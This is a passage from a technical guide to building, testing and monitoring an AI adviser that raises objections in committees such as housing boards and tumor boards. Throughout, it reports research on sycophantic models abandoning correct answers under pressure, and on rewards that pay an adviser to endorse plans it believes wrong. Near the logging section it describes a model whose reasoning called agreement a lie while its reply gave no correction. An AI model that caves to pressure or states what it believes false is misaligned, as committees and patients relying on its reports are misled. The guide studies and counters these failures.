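On the training task, the penalty lowered accuracy by less than a point and almost eliminated the calibration error. But the error on other subjects was 0.21, which is far too large for a threshold of 17% or even 37%, so a committee can't assume that a model calibrated on general questions is calibrated on the committee's cases. In a separate experiment on mathematics, starting with a short round of supervised fine-tuning gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped sharply. More recent work, such as *RL-ARC* (2026),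 uses the same combination of rewards.

### Paying for objections

A builder can also directly reward the decision to object. Suppose the adviser earns 1 point for a right objection and nothing for a wrong one or for silence. If an objection has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p, which is never less than the zero earned for silence, so the adviser can maximize its expected reward by objecting to everything.

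If the reward subtracts 0.25 points for each wrong objection, the expected reward for objecting becomes p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The table applies both rewards to the same 1,000 decisions.

| Adviser | Right and wrong objections | Wrong objections cost nothing | Wrong objections cost 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to everything | 80 and 920 | 80 | −150 |
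| Objects selectively | 40 and 46 | 40 | 28.5 |
| Never objects | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, a penalty of t / (1 − t) makes t the break-even probability. The 17% threshold derived earlier from the drawbacks and benefits of objecting corresponds to a penalty of about 0.21, and a cautious 50% threshold corresponds to a penalty of 1.

It is usually better to train the adviser to report honest probabilities, and to use separate software to apply the threshold for objecting. The right threshold depends on how willing the committee is to tolerate wrong objections, which may change when a new chair arrives. Adjusting the threshold in software takes a minute and avoids the retraining needed to change a training penalty for wrong objections.

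Rewarding the adviser when its position matches the committee's final decision is easy, because committees record their decisions, but it is probably the worst choice of reward. Suppose the committee accepts 60% of right objections. An adviser that is certain the plan is wrong will match the final decision 60% of the time if it objects, and every time if it endorses the plan and nobody else objects. It therefore gets more reward by agreeing to a plan it is certain is wrong. Rewarding only accepted objections isn't much better, because this rewards persuasiveness, and persuasive wrong objections do the most harm.

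Automated graders can introduce a weaker version of the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, but a builder might plausibly put "constructive and supportive" in a grading guide for a committee's adviser.

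### Where the examples come from

The best training cases are past decisions whose outcomes are now known. Someone has to remove everything the committee learned after deciding, including hints such as a file name that mentions a lawsuit. Outcomes don't always show whether an objection was warranted. A sound investment can lose money through bad luck, so for some cases a panel of experts should judge whether the plan was reasonable given the file at the time. Many rejected alternatives have no known outcome. For example, nobody knows how a losing bidder would have performed.

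Mistakes are rare, so a builder who wants balanced examples will include them far more often than they occur in the committee. This helps teach a model to argue both sides, but it distorts probabilities. If half of the training decisions are wrong, a model can learn to start from a 50% chance of error. For a committee that gets 8% of its decisions wrong, a reported 80% chance of error should then be only about 26%, because the odds of 4 to 1 must be multiplied by 8/92. The last round of training on probabilities should therefore use right and wrong decisions in their natural proportions, or the software should make this correction.

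Written dissents, such as judges' dissenting opinions or the minority reports of public inquiries, are another source. They show how to dispute a specific claim and cite evidence. But dissents can be wrong, and a model that learns only from them will learn that every decision deserves one. Each should come with the majority's reasons, and the collection should include unanimous decisions that turned out well. If models write some of the replies, the same model should write both the preferred and the rejected ones, so that training doesn't pick up an accidental difference between two models, as happened with OLMo 3.

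Few committees have enough cases of their own to train a model. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions, and even Pandey's small experiment used 1,000 pairs. A housing association with 60 usable decisions would do better to train the model on public or simulated cases and save its own for testing.

### When the disagreement is about values

Suppose the association is choosing between repairing an old block so that its tenants can stay and replacing it with a larger one that would house families on the waiting list. Building costs and the number of new homes are questions of fact, but how much the tenants' ties to the place should count against the needs of strangers is a value judgment, and no later event will reveal the right answer. It would therefore be meaningless here to state a 65% chance that the committee is "wrong" or to reward the model for right objections.

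Bhattacharjee and colleagues give claims based on religion or values their own label instead of marking them valid or invalid. Pandey's results also suggest treating such claims separately. Agreeing with a user's opinion involved many of the same attention heads as agreeing with a factual mistake, but the two signals were almost unrelated. Training a model to correct false claims may therefore do little to stop it from adopting the chair's values.

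For these questions, the adviser should aim to represent a view that informed people hold, in terms they would accept. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) describes a training method that could help. Each scenario appears twice, once with each of two opposing preferences and an answer to suit it, and the model trains on both versions together. The loss is a weighted sum of the model's errors on the two sides, so with equal weights it can't do well by learning only one. For the housing block, the model would learn to argue both from the tenants' attachment to their homes and from the urgency of the waiting list.

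Training on example answers teaches the model to reproduce them, and they may be caricatures if people who reject a view wrote the case for it. A builder can check by mixing the adviser's statements of the view with statements written by people who hold it, then asking other supporters which ones they would sign. If they consistently reject the adviser's statements, it has not understood their view. Someone else should check the facts, since supporters may sign a flattering statement that contains a false figure. The adviser should also present the view as one that some people hold, not as its own conclusion.

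### Is training worth it?

Prompting takes fewer resources than training, and sometimes it is enough. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, telling models to reason before answering cut conformity to an unlabelled majority by half. But telling GPT-4 to analyze a case independently in Everett's study did not stop it from repeating physicians' diagnoses. The published comparisons tend to favor training because they do not test it against strong prompting. Damani's prompted model was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so a modern chat model would probably state its confidence more accurately with the same prompt. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared their balanced models with models without that training, not with models carefully instructed to accept good corrections and resist bad ones.

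Choosing a different model may help more than either. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 resisted 99% of wrong suggestions on the easier science questions and 88% on a much harder set, without special training. Qwen2.5-7B, also without special training, resisted 2% and 0%. But a model that answers accurately may still accept wrong suggestions. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 88% of the harder questions correctly, more than o3, yet resisted only 29% of wrong suggestions. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so a builder should run similar tests on current models and include correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

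A builder should start with a strong model, hide the members' votes from it, and instruct it to reason from the file before it answers. If it still drops sound objections when a member pushes back, balanced pairs are the most promising remedy. If it keeps those objections but its probabilities are wrong, the squared penalty addresses the problem more directly. A committee that can't retrain its model can still correct the probabilities by comparing past ones with what happened, if it has enough cases.

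## Testing and monitoring the adviser's dissent

A committee should test the adviser with the same model, instructions and kind of file it plans to use, because changing any of these can change when the adviser objects. It makes sense to start with old cases, where a bad objection can't harm anyone, and to use the adviser in real meetings only after it has passed.

### Past cases with known outcomes

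Suppose the housing association has 200 past decisions with clear results, and 16 of them (8%) turned out to be wrong. Someone removes from each file everything the association learned after the decision. For each case, the adviser reads the file and reaches its own conclusion, then sees the plan and states the probability that the plan is wrong. The builder sorts these probabilities into bands and compares them with how often the plans in each band turned out to be wrong.

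| Stated probability | Cases | Average stated | Plans that were wrong | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 140 | 4% | 4 | 3% |
| 10% to 24% | 28 | 18% | 3 | 11% |
| 25% to 49% | 18 | 38% | 3 | 17% |
| 50% or more | 14 | 71% | 6 | 43% |

At the cautious starting threshold of 50%, this adviser would have objected 14 times and been right 6 times, an objection precision of 43%. It would have caught 6 of the 16 errors, an objection recall of 38%.

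The adviser overstates how likely plans are to be wrong. In the two highest bands combined, its stated probabilities averaged 52%, but only 9 of the 32 plans (28%) were wrong. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be above 47%. The software can correct this by replacing each stated probability with the observed rate for its band. The top band then counts as 43%, so none of its objections would pass a threshold of 50%. They would still be worth hearing in a committee that rejects most wrong objections, such as the hypothetical one with a threshold of 17%.

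A single calibration score would have hidden the problem because the 140 easy cases would dominate it. In the band where the adviser would speak, the stated and observed rates differ by 28 percentage points, but the average gap, weighted by the number of cases, is only 0.057. That is lower than the 0.066 of Claude Opus 5, the best-calibrated chatbot in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026).

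The builder should choose the bands after seeing the stated probabilities but before seeing the outcomes. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research in which models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. With four equal bands, nearly every case could then fall in the same one.

Sixteen errors are too few to measure recall well, since the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 65%. A builder can at least check whether the adviser's objections are stable. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) took 100 cases based on real medical consultations and had specialists approve ten changes to each that should not affect the advice, such as adding an irrelevant past illness. Every model did worse on the altered cases. If reordering the documents makes the adviser's objection to a roofing bid disappear, the objection was not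 based on the evidence.

Wu and colleagues also measured what would happen if the doctor did nothing. This risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions. Tests of a dissenting adviser need to include similar baselines by comparing it with an adviser that never objects and one that always does.

The adviser may also have seen the cases in training. To see the effect of this, Wu and colleagues gave two models the answers to the published part of their test. Both models became nearly perfect on that part but not on the private part. If the association's decisions were in the news, its test should include cases more recent than the model's training data.

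### Changing the pressure but not the evidence

A paired test gives the adviser the same case twice and changes only the opinions that committee members express. In one version, the committee favors Northgate's $380,000 roofing bid, and in the other it favors the $412,000 bid. In each version, the adviser states the probability that Northgate's final bill will exceed $412,000. The survey and the bids are identical, so the gap between the two answers shows how far the committee's opinion moved the adviser.

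| Change to the case | Desired effect on the probability |
|---|---|
| The committee favors the other bid | None |
| The chair makes the claim instead of a trainee | None |
| Five members agree instead of one | None |
| The same claim appears in the text without a speaker | None |
| Someone only asks the adviser to check again | None |
| The file gains a low fixed price for asbestos removal | Falls sharply |
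| A member reports that fixed price in the chat | Falls, pending a check |

The last two rows follow *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), which gives models the same evidence once as a reference note and once as the user's own claim. Without these rows, an adviser that never changes its position would get a perfect score.

In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests with 308 exam-style medical cases. In one experiment, after a model answered correctly, they told it that someone disagreed, without giving a reason or naming another answer. The table shows how often the model then switched to a wrong answer.

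| Who disagreed | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Three physicians | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| A hospital review committee | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |

Testing an adviser against one member at a time would therefore miss most of the problem. When the message added that the current guideline supported the model's answer, every figure fell below 1%, although no model had checked the guideline. A false claim of support could presumably make an adviser keep a wrong answer, so the builder should test for that too.

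Arguments changed GPT-4o's answers far more often than rank did. In another of the experiments, it switched from a correct answer to a particular wrong one in 3.8% of cases when faced with a physician's authority alone, and in 31.2% when someone without authority gave a made-up clinical argument. The tests should include plausible false arguments as well as confident assertions.

Findings differ on how much rank matters. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found that AI agents conformed 80% to 88% of the time whether a norm came from an executive or from casual remarks by a few colleagues. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), authority had more effect than social pressure in a single exchange, but less when the pressure continued. A builder should vary both the rank and the number of people pressing the adviser, in the opening message and again later.

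The row without a speaker matters because a repeated answer can sway a model even when no one is named as its source. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six small models by inserting six lines that asserted the same wrong answer. The models abandoned 79.4% of their correct answers when the lines came from a panel of experts, and 66.5% when the lines had no speaker. When they were only asked to check again, they changed 10.3%. Most of the effect came from the repeated answer, so hiding members' names from the adviser would do little if their conclusions stayed in the text.

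Wrong majorities can also do more harm than right ones do good. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, by Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when simulated peers were unanimously wrong, up from 15.6%. When peers were unanimously right, models corrected 51.5% of their errors, a smaller rise from 32.7%, partly because the questions they had missed were probably harder. The effect varied widely among the four small models. Wrong peers overturned 18% of Gemma-2-9B's correct answers and 96% of Qwen2.5-7B's, so a builder can't rely on averages from other models.

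#### How far should an opinion move the adviser?

An expert's opinion is some evidence, so a small shift towards it isn't necessarily sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's shift with the shift Bayes' rule justifies. Suppose the adviser puts the chance that Northgate is the wrong choice at 65% (odds of 13 to 7), and a surveyor then says that Northgate is fine. If she would say this in 90% of cases where the firm is fine and 60% of cases where it isn't, the odds should be multiplied by 60/90. That lowers the probability to about 55%, so a fall to 20% would be sycophancy.

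In practice, nobody knows those percentages, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) concludes that the boundary between reasonable and excessive updating is still an open question. A committee has a simpler reason to ask the adviser not to update on the surveyor's opinion at all. She already has a vote, so if the adviser's probability includes her opinion, the committee counts it twice.

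#### Planted errors and sound decisions

The builder plants an error by taking a sound plan and changing one document so that the plan no longer works, for example by adding an asbestos exclusion to the winning bid. Sound decisions that everyone agreed on serve as controls, because an adviser that treats unanimity as a warning sign will object to them.

Suppose the adviser objects to 21 of 30 planted errors and 3 of 30 sound decisions. Its precision in the test is 88%, but only because half of the test decisions are wrong. At the same rates, in 1,000 real decisions with 80 errors, it would make 56 right objections and 92 wrong ones, a precision of 38%. Real precision could be even lower because planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

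### What current benchmarks show

Public benchmarks help a builder choose which models to test. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight models 200 questions and then pushed back three times. With reasoning switched off, the models gave up easily checked facts in 1.3% of conversations. They adopted the user's wrong answer in 29.7% of conversations about logic puzzles where refuting that answer took many clues, and endorsed the user's position in 77% of conversations about personal choices.

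Most failures on the hard puzzles came from models that could not solve them. The models gave in 35.5% of the time on puzzles they usually got wrong and 3.5% on those they usually got right. With the maximum time to reason, neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6 Luna adopted any wrong answers on the puzzles or equations. But more reasoning may not always help. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models could use their extra steps to justify a wrong suggestion from a supposed medical expert.

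Models are more likely to give in the longer an argument goes on. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had another AI play a stubborn user who held a false belief and adapted each message to the model's last reply, for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often each model had ended up asserting that belief.

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
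| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model did not state the correct position even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its verdicts on this part of the benchmark.

The two benchmarks seem to differ on when models give in. Yang and colleagues found that 84% of the concessions that lasted to the end began with the first push, and that emotional appeals worked no better than plain repetition. In *SPINE*, models kept giving in as the conversation went on, and emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with weakening their position. The most likely explanation is that Yang and colleagues used scripted messages and stopped after three pushes, while the simulated user in *SPINE*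 could search for tactics that worked. A committee that lets its adviser respond only once avoids most of this danger, but one that lets members argue with the adviser should test it over at least as many turns as it allows them.

A builder also needs to know why an adviser changes its answer under pressure. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 each question 50 times before pushing back. Depending on the subject, the model then changed its answer in 5.5% to 16.6% of cases where its earlier answers had all agreed, and in 16.3% to 29.9% of cases where they had varied. An adviser that answers consistently but changes its answer after pushback needs better training against pressure. If its answers vary before anyone objects, it needs better information in its file, more time to reason or a stronger model.

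### Running silently beside real meetings

In a silent run, the adviser reads the files for real meetings and saves its objections, but the committee doesn't see them. This exposes problems that tests on old cases can miss, because files for a real meeting may arrive late or lack pages, whereas someone may have tidied an old file after the decision. The run also shows how many objections the adviser would raise in a normal meeting. HemaGuide's silent trial measured how often the system agreed with the board, but a trial of a dissenting adviser should focus on the disagreements and determine who was right.

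Six months may be long enough to test the adviser on a busy committee. If the committee decides 40 cases a week and gets 8% wrong, it makes about 80 errors in that time, enough to estimate the adviser's recall to within about 11 percentage points. A board that makes five decisions a month would need nearly 17 years to make as many errors at the same error rate, so it has to rely more on old and simulated cases.

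Withholding the adviser's objections from the committee creates an ethical problem when the adviser finds something dangerous. Someone outside the committee should read each objection before the decision takes effect and pass on any that could prevent serious harm. The researchers should record these cases separately, because the committee has now heard the objection.

The silent run is also the time to count how often members object unprompted. Without this baseline, nobody can tell later whether the adviser has made them object less often. But a silent run can't show whether members would accept the adviser's correct objections and reject its wrong ones.

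### A trial with groups

Researchers running a group trial should measure decisions, participation, steering and satisfaction separately, since an adviser can improve one and damage another. They should count both majority and unanimous votes when measuring decisions. They can measure participation by counting the new facts each member contributes.

Testers can measure how much the adviser steers groups by having it argue for an option chosen at random. If groups pick that option 40% of the time when the adviser argues for it and 30% when it argues for a rival, the adviser has moved the result by 10 percentage points, whatever the option's merits. Satisfaction needs a separate survey because members' impressions are a poor guide to the other measures. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, groups with GPT-4o shared more facts than unaided groups, but their members did not rate the discussion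 as more productive.

Some groups should get only a message asking them to reconsider, so that researchers can separate the effect of the objection from the effect of pausing to reconsider. The adviser should also make some wrong objections on purpose, so that researchers can measure the harm from wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues could estimate this harm only roughly because their system was seldom wrong.

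Trials of decisions need many groups. If p₁ is the share of groups that choose correctly without the adviser and p₂ the share with it, then

groups per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a rise from 33% to 43%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.466 / 0.01, or about 366 groups per arm. With three people per group and two arms, the trial needs 2,196 participants.

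| Rise in correct decisions | Groups per arm |
|---|---|
| 33% to 38% | 1,434 |
| 33% to 43% | 366 |
| 33% to 48% | 165 |
| 33% to 53% | 93 |

Alsobay and colleagues had about 70 groups per arm. They chose that number to detect a difference of two shared facts. A trial of that size has 80% power to detect an effect on decisions only if the adviser raises the success rate from 31% to at least about 54%. Their result therefore rules out a very large benefit, but not a smaller one that would still be useful.

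#### Withholding half of the objections

A working committee can randomize the adviser's objections, even though it can't recruit hundreds of groups. Whenever the adviser has an objection, software shows it to the committee half of the time, at random. This is more efficient than randomizing whole meetings, because the adviser has no direct effect on cases where it stays silent.

The earlier adviser makes 40 right and 46 wrong objections per 1,000 decisions, and the committee accepts 60% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The final decision would be wrong in 47% of cases where the objection is withheld and 24% of cases where it is visible. Detecting this difference takes about 67 objections per arm, and the adviser would produce enough for both arms in roughly 1,560 decisions. A trial that compared all decisions with and without the adviser would need about 5,400 decisions.

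Withholding a correct objection can hurt someone, so the person who screens objections during the silent run should keep screening them during the trial. The trial is also hard to justify once the committee has good evidence that the adviser helps.

### What to log and when to act

| Log for each case | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Model version, instructions and the file as the adviser received it | Trace changes in its objections |
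| The adviser's saved conclusion, probability and reasoning | Check calibration and find objections it dropped without a reason |
| Private votes before and after the objection | Measure how often members heed it |
| The reply and the result of any check | Learn why members accepted or rejected it |
| Objections that members raised themselves | Detect a decline in human dissent |
| The later outcome and who judged it | Decide whether the objection was right |

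The adviser's reasoning is worth keeping if the vendor makes it available. In one *SPINE* conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that stoplights detect cars electromagnetically, then agreed on turn 12 that stoplights weigh cars. Its reasoning on that turn described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the claim, but the reply contained no correction.

Suppose the log contains 60 objections after a year, and the association can judge 40 of them. Of these, 18 were right, and members heeded 12 of them. The other 22 were wrong, and members heeded 5. The committee therefore accepts 67% of right objections and 23% of wrong ones. With the same benefit, harm and discussion cost as in the earlier examples, the precision threshold is 28%. The adviser's precision is 45%, so the association can keep the adviser. Even if all 20 unjudged objections were wrong, its precision would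 be 30%, which is still above the threshold.

If precision had been 20%, the association should have raised the threshold for speaking. If even the adviser's most confident objections were right less than 28% of the time, a higher threshold would not help, and the association should withdraw the adviser. The association should write down these rules before the adviser starts, because members who like or dislike the adviser will be tempted to adjust them later.

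Members may also ignore correct objections. Wu and colleagues let 101 physicians consult GPT-5.4, and the physicians left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Had they added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and the AI's own. A committee that shows this pattern should try shorter reports, or give members more time to consider them, before anyone retrains the model.

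A decline in human dissent is difficult to detect in a small committee. If members raised 24 objections of their own in 120 cases during the silent run, the number would have to fall to about 13 in the next 120 before chance became an unlikely explanation. A fall could also mean that the cases became easier, so the chair should compare them with cases from meetings held without the adviser.

A new model version should go through the past cases, the paired tests and a short silent run before it advises the committee. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models are not always better calibrated, so an upgrade can make the adviser's old threshold wrong.

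### When nobody sees the rejected option

Suppose the association drops Northgate after the adviser objects. It will never see Northgate's final bill, so it can't know whether the objection was right. If it had ignored the objection, it would have found out. The log therefore contains clear results mostly for objections that members ignored, which are not a fair sample of all the adviser's objections.

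With the adviser that makes 40 right and 46 wrong objections, the committee heeds 24 of the right ones and about 5 of the wrong ones. Outcomes are visible only for the remaining 16 right and about 41 wrong objections. The adviser's precision appears to be 28% on those, but it is 47% across all its objections. The better the committee is at recognizing good objections, the worse its adviser looks. An association that judged the adviser by these visible outcomes could withdraw it even though it was working.

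A second panel can judge both options by reading the original file and choosing for itself, without knowing what the committee decided or what the adviser said. This avoids hindsight, but panelists with the same training as the committee may make the same mistakes. The panel's own errors also distort measured recall. If it misjudges 10% of plans at random, it will wrongly reject about 87 of the 874 sound decisions the adviser did not object to. An adviser that catches half of the committee's errors will then appear to catch only a quarter.

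Waiting for outcomes avoids relying on anyone's opinion, but it takes time, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Luck can also make a sound plan look bad. The committee can learn little about the rejected bid from the outcome of the chosen one unless both depend on the same fact, such as whether the roof contains asbestos.

Expert adjudicators are the most flexible choice because they can consider the file, the objection and what happened later. But knowing the outcome can bias their judgment, and a well-written objection can persuade them as easily as it persuades the committee. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis although the explanations contained errors. Adjudicators should therefore first judge the plan from the original file, then read the adviser's claims in plain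 wording, and only then learn the outcome. Recording their verdict at each step shows how much hindsight changed their minds.

Agreement among the experts is reassuring but doesn't prove them right. The specialists Wu and colleagues recruited rated medical actions without seeing each other's ratings. On clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, their scores were within two points of each other on a nine-point scale 95.5% of the time. But most worked at academic hospitals, so they may have shared habits. Bokov and colleagues cite research on second opinions showing that it is sometimes impossible to tell which of two doctors was more accurate. The log needs an "unknown" category for such cases, and the association should calculate precision twice, first counting all the unknown objections as right, then counting them all as wrong.

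Randomly withholding some objections partly solves this problem. The association can compare average cost overruns on projects where it saw the objection with those on projects where the objection was withheld, without deciding which individual objections were right. This works only if the association can measure outcomes the same way in both groups, and it requires far more decisions than most boards make.

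## Using a dissenting adviser on a tumor board

A tumor board usually learns about a patient from a form and a bundle of reports. In the prospective study by Buhr and colleagues, the form listed the diagnosis, the tumor's stage, scans, pathology, earlier treatment, other illnesses and the question for the board. A doctor presents the case, the specialists discuss it, and the board agrees on a recommendation. Patients do not normally attend, so one of their doctors explains the recommendation to them later.

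Boards have little time for each case. Researchers filmed 30 meetings of three British boards, which discussed 822 patients. *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer* reports that the boards' average time per patient ranged from 2 minutes 25 seconds to 3 minutes 20 seconds. *Cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, which used the same recordings, reports that the shortest discussion lasted six seconds and the longest over 15 minutes. *Multi-disciplinary team meetings for lung cancer in Norway and Denmark* found that lung cancer boards in those countries averaged about five minutes per patient and postponed some decisions because they needed more tests.

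The British boards discussed an average of 33 cases per meeting. An adviser that objects to 86 of every 1,000 decisions, like the hypothetical one used to set the threshold, would object about three times in such a meeting, adding about nine minutes if each objection takes three. A one-minute private vote on every case would add about half an hour, so members should record their opinions while preparing for the meeting.

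Surgeons did 47% of the talking in the British meetings, specialist nurses 4% and coordinators 1%, according to *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*. Many of the questions were surgical, so these shares don't prove that nurses withheld objections, but a nurse may be the only person present who knows what the patient wants.

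### What boards leave out

*Medical and Nonmedical Information during Multidisciplinary Team Meetings in Cancer Care* examines 336 case discussions on three boards. Members mentioned the patient's other illnesses (comorbidities) in 48.5% of cases, psychological state in 8.9% and treatment preferences in 4.2%. Nearly all patients have preferences, though some have no other illness to mention. *No decision about me without me* (Taylor, Finnegan-John and Green, 2014) cites research showing that ignoring such information can lead to recommendations that patients reject, which delays treatment.

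A study in Bonn gives a rough idea of how often a patient's wishes or health lead to a different treatment from the one the board recommended. *Cross-sectional increase of adherence to multidisciplinary tumor board decisions* checked 3,815 recommendations and found that doctors carried out 80.1% of them, while in 8.3% the patient received something different. The patient's wishes explained 36.5% of those differences, and comorbidities or side effects explained 24.1%. Together, these reasons account for about 190 cases, or 5% of all recommendations. An adviser could have anticipated only some of them, since patients change their minds and side effects often appear after treatment starts.

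### How much boards change and differ

Boards often change the plan a doctor brings to them, but estimates vary widely. *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice* includes one study in which the board changed 1.6% of plans and another in which it changed 42.7%. In *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons' Initial Recommendations*, a study of 216 patients, the board added to the surgeon's plan in 38.4% of cases and replaced it in 25%. These figures don't show how many of the changes were improvements.

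Another board might have changed the plan differently. In *The sarcoma ring trial*, Roohani, Handtke and colleagues (2025) sent the same five cases of soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, to 21 specialist boards in Germany and Austria. In the median case, only 7 of the 21 boards recommended the most common plan. Grouping similar plans together raised that figure only to 10. Yet the boards rated their internal agreement at an average of 9.5 out of 10. A unanimous board is therefore weak evidence that other experts would choose the same treatment. *Lung Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making Challenges in Perioperative NSCLC* cites similar disagreements between boards about locally advanced lung cancer.

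### Comparing models with boards

Most studies of language models and tumor boards give a model the written case without the board's decision, then count how often the model's recommendation matches the board's. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) used 100 cases from Aachen, half of them bile duct cancers and half cancers of the liver cells. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) used 107 cases from a South Korean board for bile duct and pancreatic cancers. The largest study, *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026), covered 300 patients in Ankara.

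*Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models* (Buhr, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on simulated head and neck cases before the prospective study in Mainz.

| Cancer | Cases | Model | What had to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bile duct | 50 | GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Type of treatment | 80%; 56% |
| Liver cell | 50 | GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Type of treatment | 66%; 38% |
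| Bile duct and pancreas | 107 | Four models | Type of treatment | 49% to 73% |
| Colorectal | 300 | Gemini 2.5; MedGemma | Type of treatment | 85%; 70% to 74% |
| Head and neck, simulated | 25 | GPT-4o; Llama 3 | Cure or palliative care | 84%; 92% |
| Head and neck, simulated | 25 | GPT-4o; Llama 3 | First-choice treatment | 52%; 48% |
| Head and neck, real | 17 | gemma-3-12b; gpt-oss-20b | Cure or palliative care | 94%; 59% |
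| Head and neck, real | 17 | gemma-3-12b; gpt-oss-20b | First-choice treatment | 35%; 41% |

Agreement rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. On the same 17 patients, gemma-3-12b agreed with the board 94% of the time about whether to aim for a cure and 35% of the time about how. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, report 95.2% agreement on 125 pancreatic cancer cases, but only on a broad category of initial management. Comparisons between models can also mislead. In the colorectal study, Gemini 2.5 had treatment guidelines in its prompt and MedGemma did not, so the study can't show which model is better.

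Models do worse on tests that require more detail. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tested 14 models on real board discussions, and the best scored 2.78 out of 5 for matching the board's conclusions. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (de Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) graded systems on 72 real cases using 1,147 case-specific criteria. The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.594 out of 1. The program that wrote the criteria had seen the real decisions, so this score also partly measures agreement with doctors.

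### Why agreement is the wrong target

The rate at which an adviser agrees with a tumor board can't distinguish the best possible dissenter from one that does only harm. Suppose a board gets 8 of 100 decisions wrong. A model that copies the board scores 100% for agreement and corrects nothing. An adviser that is right about every patient scores 92%, because each of its eight justified objections counts as an error. An adviser that endorses all eight mistakes and objects to eight good plans also scores 92%.

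The target also depends on the hospital. In the median sarcoma case, a model that recommended the most common plan would have been right at 7 of the 21 hospitals.

Palzer and colleagues say they do not treat agreement as correctness, and their results illustrate why. Claude scored poorly on bile duct cancer largely because it recommended more tests first in 22 of 50 cases, compared with 3 for the board. Some of those recommendations may have been sensible, since 19 of the 50 patients had no tissue sample confirming the diagnosis, but no independent expert judged them.

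Farzaliyeva and colleagues asked two senior board members to grade the safety of Gemini's recommendations separately from their agreement with the board's decisions. The members judged 83.7% safe and 81.7% in full agreement. The two figures may be so close because the graders, as board members, considered the board's decisions safe. Evaluating a dissenting adviser requires graders from another hospital who don't know which plan came from the board.

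#### Guidelines as the target

Published treatment guidelines provide a standard independent of the board. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the guidelines and 30 cases of patients who had just had surgery. The model and the board each followed the German guidelines fully in 21 cases, though the two sets of cases were not identical.

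| | Board followed guidelines | Board departed |
|---|---|---|
| Model followed guidelines | 17 | 4 |
| Model departed | 4 | 5 |

The board and the model both departed in 5 of the 30 cases, so if all 9 of the board's departures were mistakes, the model would have flagged at most 4 of them. The expected overlap by chance is 2.7 cases, so an overlap of 5 suggests correlated error, which limits any adviser. But with only 30 cases, an overlap of 5 or more would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

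However, Krollmann and colleagues point out that a board may have good reasons to depart, such as a patient's frailty, and that some guidelines leave the choice open. Disagreement may therefore often indicate a hard case rather than a wrong plan. The Korean study also supports this interpretation. All four models differed from the board in 17 of 107 cases, and this was much more common when the board had recorded low confidence.

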